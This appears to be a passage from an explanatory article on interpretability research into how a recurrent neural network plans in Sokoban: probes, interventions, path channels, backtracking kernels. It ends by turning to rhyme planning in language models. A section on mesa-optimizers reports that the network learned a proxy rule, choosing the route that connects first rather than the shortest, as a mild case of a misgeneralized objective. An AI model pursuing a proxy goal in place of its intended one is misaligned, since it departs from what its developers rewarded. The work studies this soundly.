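Researchers knew where to look for Leela's future moves only because each puzzle came with its best line of play. For an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could read the intended route of every box from the network's activations, one square of the board at a time. They could also follow the routes as they formed, before the agent had moved. Each part of the plan is tied to a specific place on the board, but the whole plan appears in all three of the agent's main layers.

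### A game with irreversible mistakes

A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Stepping onto a box's square pushes the box one square further in the same direction, if no wall or other box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box can also block the only corridor to another box.

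The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of eight by eight squares. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses a small amount at every step. An agent that always went for the nearest target would earn some points quickly but sometimes make the level unsolvable. Foreseeing this can require tracing the effects of a push over dozens of moves.

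### A network with no built-in planner

AI systems that play such games well often combine a model of the game's rules with a planning algorithm written by programmers. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used neither. They trained a general-purpose network from rewards alone and tested whether it learned to behave like a planner.

Their design is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. It stores a grid of numbers for each channel, called the cell state, and updates each grid using the board, the output of the layer below and its own earlier values. Learned gates control how much of the old cell state is kept at each update.

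The version that most later studies use has three of these layers, each with 32 channels that line up with the board. For every move, the agent runs the whole stack three times, so one move involves nine layer updates in sequence. Each run is called a tick and starts with the top layer's last output feeding into the bottom layer. The memory also carries over from move to move, so the agent can continue a computation while it walks. After the last tick, a fully connected network turns the result into action probabilities.

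The layers use three-by-three kernels, so detailed information travels about one square per update. A shortcut also gives every square the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board. This spreads information faster but doesn't preserve where it came from.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An agent with a built-in procedure for imagining future moves solved 84%. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC agent's performance fell by only 3.5%.

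### Thinking time and pacing

A planner should do better with more time, so Guez and colleagues held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On medium levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times, the DRC agents solved about 5% more. A network with an ordinary memory instead of a grid-shaped one did not improve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a similar gain of 4.7% from giving its own trained copy of the agent six extra steps. In the levels the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

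The team also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step costs points. They call this pacing, and counted 13,702 loops in the medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent had learned to pace because it gained time to compute, and several tests supported this:

- Six steps of forced waiting at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
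- When the team replaced a loop with an equally long wait, the agent then took the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the agent with the option of standing still at a lower cost than walking, it replaced many of its loops with pauses.

The agent doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe for pacing reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering "yes".

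These experiments show that the agent benefits from extra computation, but not what the computation does. A network might need several ticks just to work out which parts of a crowded board are connected. Distinguishing this from planning requires looking at the activations.

### What a probe reads from one square

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC agent of the same size and checked whether it formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them, which were their three requirements for planning. They first had to guess what form a plan would take. Since a push affects only neighboring squares, they expected the agent to attach its plan to individual squares, using two concepts.

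*Agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto a square, if it does so again before the level ends. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it does so again. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

Suppose a board has three rows and four columns. The agent stands at the left end of the middle row with a box immediately to its right, and the target is in the top right corner. The agent can push the box right twice, walk to the square below it and push it up. The correct labels before the first move are shown below, with the box's direction first and the agent's second. A dash means "never".

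| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – (target) |
| Middle row | – / – (agent) | right / from left (box) | right / from left | up / from below |
| Bottom row | – / – | – / – | – / from above | – / from left |

The first labels trace the box's route to the target, and the second labels trace the agent's walk. After the first push, both labels in the second column of the middle row become "never", because that part of the plan is complete.

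The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each level had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the cell state earlier in the level. A one-square probe receives only a single layer's 32 numbers for the square being labeled, and a nine-square probe also receives the numbers for the eight squares around it. Baseline probes receive the same squares of the raw board instead of the activations.

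Since most squares are never used again, a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five classes and averaged them. Such a probe would score only about 0.2 on this measure.

| Concept and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
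| Agent approach, nine squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, nine squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The raw board is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because one square of it shows only a wall, a box or empty floor, while the activations at that square may already contain information from all over the board. The gap therefore shows that the network has brought useful information to the square but, as with Leela's probe, doesn't prove that the activations contain the plan itself.

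Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent represents its plan as a list of the actions it will take one to ten steps ahead. Probes for these actions received a layer's entire cell state and had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes, but they beat their baseline by only a modest margin. The agent seems to organize its plan by location, with no simple record of the order in which it will visit the squares.

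### Local on the board, spread through the network

The probe scores bear on two kinds of localization, the first of which is across the squares of the board. Using a nine-square probe instead of a one-square probe raises scores by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the agent's activations, but roughly doubles them on the raw board. The gain on activations would be much larger if the agent scattered the label for one square over the activations of neighboring squares. Most of the information about what will happen on a square is therefore in the activations for that square.

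The second kind is localization within the network. The scores are similar in all three layers, so the agent doesn't keep its plan in any single layer. A one-square probe also reads all 32 channels, so it can't show whether a few of them carry the plan. A researcher who wanted to change the plan for one square would know which position to edit, but couldn't tell from the probe scores which layer to edit.

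How the plan is spread across layers depends on the agent's design. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per move. It represented box directions robustly only in layers 6 to 8, and agent directions only in layers 8 and 9. Interventions on the box plan worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though probes for the plan were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

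### Plans that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues applied a probe to every square after each tick, which let them draw the agent's plan as a set of arrows and see it develop. Some routes grew forward from a box toward a target, while others grew backward from a target until they reached a box or a route coming from one. Several routes often grew during the same tick, which a convolutional network can do easily because it updates every square at once.

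The arrows also changed when a route wouldn't work. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, the arrows followed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

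The drawings don't show what caused the revisions. The network may have predicted the result of the first route and rejected it, or it may have applied local rules that remove an arrow wherever the agent couldn't get behind the box. The researchers also handpicked the examples from levels they designed to make plans easy to see.

Changing the walls during a level gave more mixed results. When the researchers blocked a planned route, the agent found a way around in all five examples. When they opened a shortcut, the agent took it in three examples and stayed on its longer route in two. An agent that kept comparing alternatives should have switched in those two as well. The researchers conjecture that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops working on them.

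A larger experiment linked the growth of plans to the benefit from extra thinking time. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target would block the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor had the shortest length, 2, but needed three thinking steps to do so at the longest, 14. In the examples the researchers drew, a planned path grew backward along the corridor, and the agent's first move changed once that path reached the entrance.

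This fits a plan that grows square by square, although any kind of information would take longer to cross a longer corridor. The probes showed that the information crossing it was a path the agent would later follow. The average accuracy of the decoded plans across 1,000 ordinary levels also rose over the 15 ticks of a five-step wait.

Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, a method that works from the start and the goal at once until the two halves meet. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* is more doubtful. It concludes, with low confidence, that its agent doesn't search in the strict sense of choosing the best of several evaluated plans. The agent's plans changed over time, but the paper found no sign that it held several complete plans at once or recorded what each plan was worth. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only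 weakly related to the number of positions A* had to examine. The two papers largely agree on the observations. Like the imaginary robot that repairs a blocked route, the agent may be planning without comparing alternatives.

### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the agent uses them. Adding a linear probe's weights for one answer to the activations at a square raises that answer's score there. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

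| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random weights, but the trained weights did better on average in every layer. The edits also changed the decoded plan to follow the long way. Editing one layer was often enough even though the other two also represent the plan, presumably because the layers feed into one another at every tick.

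However, layers with similar probe scores can have different functions. In another 200 corridor levels that the agent couldn't solve without extra thinking time, the researchers tried to supply the insight that this time normally provides. One edit marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, and another marked the nearer box for pushing aside. In layer 2, the entrance edit worked very well, but the box edit worked no better than random weights. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the entrance edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts within the plan in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and that layer 3 can still update the boxes' routes.

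*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a harder test, on about 24,000 situations from standard difficult levels. A probe that read all three layers together predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases. Edits that would have left a box obviously stuck often failed. When all three alternative directions were tried and any one working counted as a success, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

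Editing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. Bush and colleagues reported success rates of over 90%, but their levels gave the agent a free choice between two paths, and they also marked the whole short path as "never". In ordinary levels, the boxes' routes largely determine where the agent has to walk. The team concluded that the agent follows its box plan first and uses its own planned directions when the boxes leave the choice open.

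When the team stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The edits had changed the plan, but the process that produces plans kept running.

### Early training, other networks and another game

The plans appear early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Copies with more readable plans tended to gain more from five thinking steps on medium levels. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this alone is weak evidence of a connection. The copies that solved more levels with extra thinking steps were also those whose decoded plans improved during those steps, which is stronger evidence.

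Plans of this kind don't require a recurrent network. Bush and colleagues trained a network with 24 separate blocks of layers and no memory. Probes for box directions improved until about the tenth block, and probes for agent directions until about the sixteenth, so the network may have planned the boxes' routes before the agent's. In a smaller memoryless network from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a probe that read every layer reached an F1 score of 84.5%, compared with 63.9% for the best single-layer probe, probably because different layers held different parts of the plan.

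The evidence from Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and moving ghosts, is weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on it and found little sign of the original agent approach concept. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but its direction of travel was much easier to decode from nine squares than from one. They report no interventions for this game. Ghosts make the distant future uncertain, so a plan for the whole level would be less useful than in Sokoban.

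A partial replication, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026), gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the original research question, but not the findings or web access. The AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best on probing and less well on interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. This is some evidence that the plan representations are easy to rediscover, but it isn't fully independent, because Chung also worked on the original study and the paper may have been in the AI models' training data.

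### Replacing the output stage

The final fully connected network accepts only boards of the size used in training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* replaces it with simple probes that read the next action from the third layer at every square, then combines their outputs. On medium levels, the combined probes agreed with the original network 77.9% of the time. The modified agent could play on larger boards, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than ten squares in both directions, some with more than four boxes.

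The three recurrent layers can therefore plan without the output stage they were trained with, so they are a separable component in a coarse sense. But they make up most of the agent's sequential computation, and they must also represent walls, boxes and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced the planning through individual channels and kernels to find out whether it divides into smaller parts.

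## The Sokoban agent's planning mechanism, channel by channel

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account so far of how a trained network plans. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It examines every channel of the DRC agent from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, along with the kernels that connect the channels. It explains how the agent starts a route for a box, lengthens it, gives it up at a dead end and chooses between two routes. But the same channels and kernels do several of these jobs at once, and they make up most of the agent's recurrent layers.

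### What the 96 channels hold

The team inspected all 96 channels in the agent's three recurrent layers and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which the agent will push a box off a square | 20 |
| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more of these directions together | 29 |
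| Grid next action | The next move, marked on the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, marked on every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the team could identify clearly | 21 |

The first three groups contain the 59 path channels, which leaves 37 others. A researcher can follow a box's route from square to square in the path channels, but only after adjusting the grids, because many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board and some use strongly negative numbers where others use positive ones.

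To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the moves still to come. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels and 0.40 for the unlabeled ones. Without the future moves, these averages fell to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.16. So the unlabeled channels also seem to contain some information about future moves, and which channels belong among the 59 is partly a matter of judgment.

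The box- and agent-movement channels are divided into short-term channels, which represent roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which represent roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The agent needs both when two boxes will cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. It keeps the later "down" in a long-term channel because an active short-term "right" suppresses the short-term "down" on that square. After the first push, the suppression ends and the long-term channel's value passes into the short-term one. Bush and colleagues found little sign that their agent keeps an ordered list of actions, and the two horizons show how such an agent can plan with only a rough record of order.

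### Resetting and editing the channels

The team used an ablation to find out which channels the agent relies on to remember its plan. At each step, they ran the network on the previous board, starting from an empty memory, and copied the results into a chosen group of channels. Those channels could still respond to a recent board but couldn't accumulate information over a longer time.

| Channels reset | Number | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
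|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Resetting 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as resetting the 37 other channels. The agent evidently keeps most of its unfinished planning in path channels. But the test doesn't show that the agent could plan without the other channels, because they kept computing throughout.

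A second experiment tested whether the labels were good enough to control the agent. At 10,000 moments in ordinary levels, the team edited channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action. They compared the results with those of the earlier probe-based edits.

| What the team edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
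| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

These rates use the generous count, in which an edit succeeds if it can produce any alternative action. For boxes, the channels beat the probe by less than four percentage points, which is within the reported uncertainty. For the agent's own path, they beat it by a large margin. The team attributes the remaining failures to including moments when the agent was pushing a box, since its path matters only when it isn't.

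Editing the eight next-action channels steered the agent most reliably, but these channels encode only the next move. A researcher who ranked channels by how well they steer the agent would therefore put these first and learn almost nothing about how it plans.

### Starting a route

To find out how the network fills the path channels, the team turned from activations to weights. Each recurrent layer computes its output, called the hidden state, from four grids known as gates:

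h = o × tanh(f × c + i × j)

Here c is the layer's stored cell state, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The gates i and o can be positive or negative, while j and f lie between 0 and 1. Kernels compute all four from the picture of the board, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output. If a channel drives j to 0 on a square, nothing new can enter the cell state there, whatever the value of i.

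The hidden state carries most of the information from one step to the next. When the team replaced the cell state with its average at the start of each step, the solve rate fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent couldn't solve any level. Bush and colleagues had trained their probes on the cell state, but this doesn't undermine their results, since the two states look very similar in this network.

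The part of the network that processes the picture has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could combine its kernels with those of the gates and inspect a single nine-by-nine kernel from the picture to each gate. In a box-right channel, such a kernel typically activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. A box that moves right from its starting square will cross the squares to its right, and a box that reaches a target by moving right will come from the squares to the target's left. The other directions work the same way. The channels therefore mark a few squares of possible route near both the box and the target before any recurrent computation.

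### Lengthening it and stopping at walls

Kernels inside the recurrent layers then extend these segments. One kind, which the team calls linear plan extension, copies an activation to the next square in the channel's own direction, so "right" on one square produces "right" on the square to its right. A matching kernel copies it the opposite way, from a target back toward the box. Together, these kernels produce the growth from both ends of a route that Bush and colleagues had observed with a probe.

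A second kind of kernel handles turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Its weights are smaller, so a segment usually continues straight and turns only where the straight extension has stopped.

On their own, the extension kernels would extend routes too far. In the team's example, a route for a box to the left of a target runs onto the box's square at one end and the target's square at the other. The picture kernels and some entity channels cancel this by adding negative values on those squares. Negative values at walls likewise keep routes from running through the walls.

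The clean pattern in these kernels comes from averaging them. When the team displayed the individual kernels that extend box-down routes, many had the expected pattern but most didn't. The average is informative because the network's behavior depends on the sum of the kernels, but a researcher who examined a single kernel at random would probably not recognize what it contributes.

### Giving up a dead end

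The network uses the same kernels to abandon a route. An invented example shows how. Take four squares in a row, with a box on the first and a wall on the fourth, and suppose that a "right" channel has these values:

1, 1, 1, −3

Hold the first and last values fixed and replace each of the others, at every update, with half its left neighbor plus half its right neighbor. The left half plays the part of the forward kernel and the right half that of the backward kernel. After one update the row reads

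1, 1, −1, −3

and after two it reads

1, 0, −1, −3

The negative value has started to erase the route, moving from the wall back toward the box. The agent didn't need a separate rule for backtracking, because the rule that spreads positive values along a route also spreads negative ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced one case on a 20-by-20 board. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue up or turn left. It continued up, because straight extension is stronger than turning, then turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The channel became strongly negative there, and the negative value spread back along the route to the junction, weakening the first branch until the other took over. The network had found a correct route about nine steps after the start. When the researchers forced the value at the second wall to be positive, the backtracking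 stopped and the plan ran straight through the wall.

They repeated the test on many squares where a route had lost more than half its strength right after a neighboring square turned negative. Making the neighbor positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The team attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions and avoiding positions where a box gets stuck. They expect that leaving out those cases would raise the short-term figure, but they haven't tested this.

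### Choosing between two equal routes

The team built a level where a target lies below and to the right of a box on open floor. The agent can push the box down then right, or right then down, and both routes are equally long. The team followed the box-down and box-right channels through the first few steps. With three ticks per step and the first tick counted as 1, the plan developed as follows.

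| Tick | State of the plan |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both routes are already visible. On the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong. |
| 2 to 8 | The extension kernels lengthen both routes, straight and around the corners, until they meet the target or an obstacle. |
| 6 | "Down" wins on the box's square. |
| After 6 | The right-then-down route fades, and the down-then-right route remains. |

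The choice comes from kernels that connect the short-term channels for different directions. On each square, every direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. The team calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels aren't part of it, so a plan for later can survive on a square where another direction is about to win.

In this level, "down" took the lead because the weights make it strengthen itself slightly more than "right" does. The tie therefore breaks the same way regardless of the board.

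The researchers then set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the level again, and both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that those kernels select between the routes, at least in this level, which the team designed to show the mechanism as clearly as possible.

### From the box's route to the agent's next step

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. The kernels from one box-down channel to an agent-down channel copy the route and shift it up by one square. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

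The grid-next-action channels then isolate the move on the agent's current square, partly by subtracting activations elsewhere on the route. Taking the maximum over the board copies that move to every square of the pooled-next-action channels, and the output stage reads it from there. After the move, the picture kernels detect the new positions of the agent and any pushed box, and cancel the completed part of the plan.

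### How closely this matches a search

The five parts of the programmer's search in the robot game each have a counterpart in the Sokoban agent, though the boundaries are different.

| Part of a search | Counterpart in the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Target positions in the picture and entity channels, and the kernels that start and stop routes at them |
| Generator of candidates | Picture kernels that start segments, and extension kernels that lengthen them |
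| Model of the moves | The same extension kernels |
| Evaluator | The strength of the activations that make up a route |
| Selector | Inhibition between directions on the same square |
| Backtracking | The extension kernels again, carrying negative values |

The same activations thus serve as both the plan and the estimate of how good it is. In A*, a program can store a route in one variable and its score in another, so a researcher can change the score without changing the route. In the Sokoban agent, the only way to make a route count as better is to strengthen the activations that represent it. A route's value also settles gradually as neighboring squares influence one another, so it isn't a single number. Each of the three layers has its own version of the plan and these values.

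The extension kernels are also a limited model of the moves. They encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, but they don't predict the whole board after the push, and the network plans for each box separately. Some of the agent's skill at keeping boxes from blocking one another must therefore come from mechanisms the team didn't describe, perhaps including the 21 unlabeled channels, which appear to matter more on difficult levels.

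The ICLR version claims less than the earlier version. The earlier title and abstract refer to a transition model and a value function. The published abstract by Taufeeque and colleagues mentions a "planning-like algorithm" and only part of a transition model, with no mention of a value function.

The account doesn't explain some of the agent's behavior. It sometimes pushes one box partway, turns to another and then comes back to the first, which saves walking, but the team can't explain when or how it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can also change which plan the agent follows, for no apparent reason. Routes tend to grow toward boxes and targets instead of in all directions, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

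### Other training runs

The team looked for the same structure in four more copies of the agent, each trained from different random starting weights. They labeled channels with a program instead of by eye. The program labels a channel if its activations predict some future move accurately enough. On the original network, it recovered the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of the new networks, 21 to 28 of them concerned with boxes. All four networks had short- and long-term channels, and their extension kernels looked much like the original ones. Inhibition between directions was a little less consistent, since the team reports the full pattern in only most of the networks. The mechanism therefore wasn't an accident of one training run. But all five networks share a design and a game, and a convolutional design makes it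 natural to store a plan one square at a time and extend it to neighboring squares. The researchers acknowledge that a transformer might learn something quite different.

They also followed the inhibition through training, using saved copies of the original network. They measured how strongly the short-term channels for each direction connect to themselves (s) and to the other directions (x), then calculated

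(s − x) / (|s| + |x|)

This measure equals 1 when each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, and −1 in the opposite case. It rose from about −1 to 1 within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. The connections grew stronger afterward but kept the same pattern. Bush and colleagues had found that readable plans appear early in training. In this network, at least one part of the mechanism behind them does too.

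### Making the plan reach further

An account of a mechanism is more convincing if it can explain a failure and suggest a repair. With an output probe that works on boards of any size, the agent solved the backtracking level at 20 by 20 squares but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It also failed on zigzag corridors in boards larger than 15 by 15. It failed because activations in the path channels faded as a route grew longer, and after 10 to 15 squares they were too weak to extend it. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, where the kernels never needed to carry a route further.

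The researchers multiplied all the recurrent kernels, which update the hidden state, by 1.2. The agent then solved the backtracking level at 40 by 40 and the zigzags up to 25 by 25. One passage in the paper gives the successful factor as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and shows that 1.4 fails on the 40-by-40 level. There, the stronger kernels trapped the plan in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

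This repair supports the account of extension because it follows directly from the idea that fading activations were the problem. The failure at 1.4 also fits the account, because a network that backtracks by weakening routes must still be able to weaken them.

Multiplying only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than multiplying all the recurrent kernels. If the planner were a self-contained part, strengthening that part alone should have been enough. The narrower change may have been less effective because the signals that stop and redirect routes come partly from other channels and need to be strengthened along with the routes.

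### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, because they have identified one, its planning process and its learned value function. ("Agentic" distinguishes it from an earlier proposal that some transformers internally run a simple statistical fitting procedure.) An earlier post about the same network, *Pacing Outside the Box*, had already called it a mesa-optimizer, mostly because extra thinking time improved its play. A commenter objected that Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to search internally through possible options, and that extra time might only let the network extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without memory would.

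The later findings answer much of this objection by showing that the network uses the extra time to lengthen routes, discard some and pick one. The commenter's description is still correct in a sense, because the whole mechanism consists of convolutions that spread features across the board, but those features represent future moves, including alternatives that the network rejects.

Whether this counts as search depends on how much the network compares. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* had tentatively concluded that this agent doesn't do that. The specially built level with two equal routes is some evidence that it does, since the network held two full routes for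 a box, each with a strength, and suppressed one. But this evidence covers only one box in one level. Nobody has shown that the network compares whole solutions, which would include the order of the boxes and the target for each. The evidence supports only a search over routes for individual boxes.

The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the case for that is weaker. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, so if a route's strength estimated the training reward, longer routes should have lower strength. According to the team, the path channels don't account for length at all.

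The network seems to favor whichever route connects to the target first. In one experiment, a level had a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the target, and the network started with both drawn except for their last two squares. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activations, and the network chose it. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. In ordinary play, the first route to connect is usually the shortest, because routes grow about one square per update, so the agent behaves almost as if it were minimizing steps.

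This is a small, harmless case of what worried Hubinger and colleagues. The developers rewarded short solutions, but the network learned to select the first route to connect, which gives nearly the same results in training. Choosing the longer route here takes six extra pushes and loses the agent about 0.6 points in a game where finishing earns 10. The team detected the difference by working out how the network chooses and building a situation where the two standards favor different routes. The situation was artificial, though, because they wrote the half-finished routes into the network themselves.

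The missing step cost can also count against the claim. An optimizer in the strict sense scores its options by an objective, and a rule such as "keep the route that connects first" may be too simple to qualify. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, which the training procedure uses. The researchers think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, it reflects the length of the plan, but the network doesn't use that length to choose a route. In their slides, they describe what they found as "sort of a value function", though they still present the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

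The project began with a simpler network that raises the same question. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent convolutional network trained to draw the path between two points in a loop-free maze. Its output at each step suggests that it marks the two points positive and the dead ends negative, then spreads both values along the corridors until only the path remains positive. The author calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable learned optimizers.

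The Sokoban agent is a much better example of a mesa-optimizer because it backtracks and chooses between routes, but it has nearly the same limitation. Although its targets can be anywhere on the board, its weights are specialized for getting boxes to them. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if "put boxes on targets" counts as explicitly represented when the activations hold the positions and the weights hold the rest. On a stricter reading, it has a learned search but no separate objective that the search uses.

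### Legible parts that share the same channels

The agent's planning uses 59 of its 96 recurrent channels, spread over all three layers. This spread is partly functional. A kernel moves information only one square at a time, so having path channels in every layer lets a route grow by several squares per step. The two time horizons also require more channels. A network that kept its plan in a few channels of one layer would presumably plan more slowly.

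Planning makes up most of the recurrent computation but uses a minority of the network's weights. The network has about 1.28 million parameters, and 0.8 million of them are in the output stage, which a probe with only 135 parameters can largely replace.

The output stage and the next-action channels come closest to being separable components, but neither does any planning. Within the planner, the best candidate is the selection mechanism. Zeroing the kernels that connect the channels for two directions removed the choice between the routes but left the routes intact. Removing whole channels one at a time would not have isolated these kernels, because they are connections between channels. They may also do more than select a route, because the network makes its turns by passing activation between the channels for different directions. Cutting all such connections would probably leave an agent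 that could plan only in straight lines.

The other parts overlap more. Deleting the path channels would remove the candidate routes and their values together. Weakening the extension kernels to prevent backtracking would also prevent routes from growing. A researcher can read this agent's plan, identify the steps that produce it and predict how it will fail on a large board, but can't replace the evaluator, because no part of the network only evaluates routes.

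## Planned words and represented values in language models

The Sokoban agent is a small network trained on one game, and its board gave researchers an obvious place to look for each part of a plan. Language models have billions of parameters and produce text one token at a time. Researchers have looked for plans in them mainly by studying rhyme, because the last word of a line has to fit a word that came much earlier. In one model, they found a planned word at a single position in the text, before the line began. Others later tested open models and found a similar site in few of them. Language-model agents also sometimes represent which action is better but take a worse one.

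### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have settled on "rabbit" first and written a line that leads there.

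To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, much like those Lin and colleagues trained for Leela. Many of its 30 million features correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers traced, one prompt at a time, which features activated which others and led to the output. The substitute only approximates the original, and the traces use the original's attention weights without explaining them. The team therefore treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by editing the original model's activations.

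The team traced "rabbit" back to the newline token, which marks the break between the two lines. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing one position at a time. This changed the last word only at the newline.

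The planned word also affected the words before it. Tracing back from the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line usually changed to fit that word. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

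The 70% figure measures how well the model follows a word researchers inserted, not how often it plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute model may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as successes.

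### Looking for the same site in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using only linear probes and activation patching. They checked separately whether a probe can read the coming rhyme at a position and whether the model uses the information at that position.

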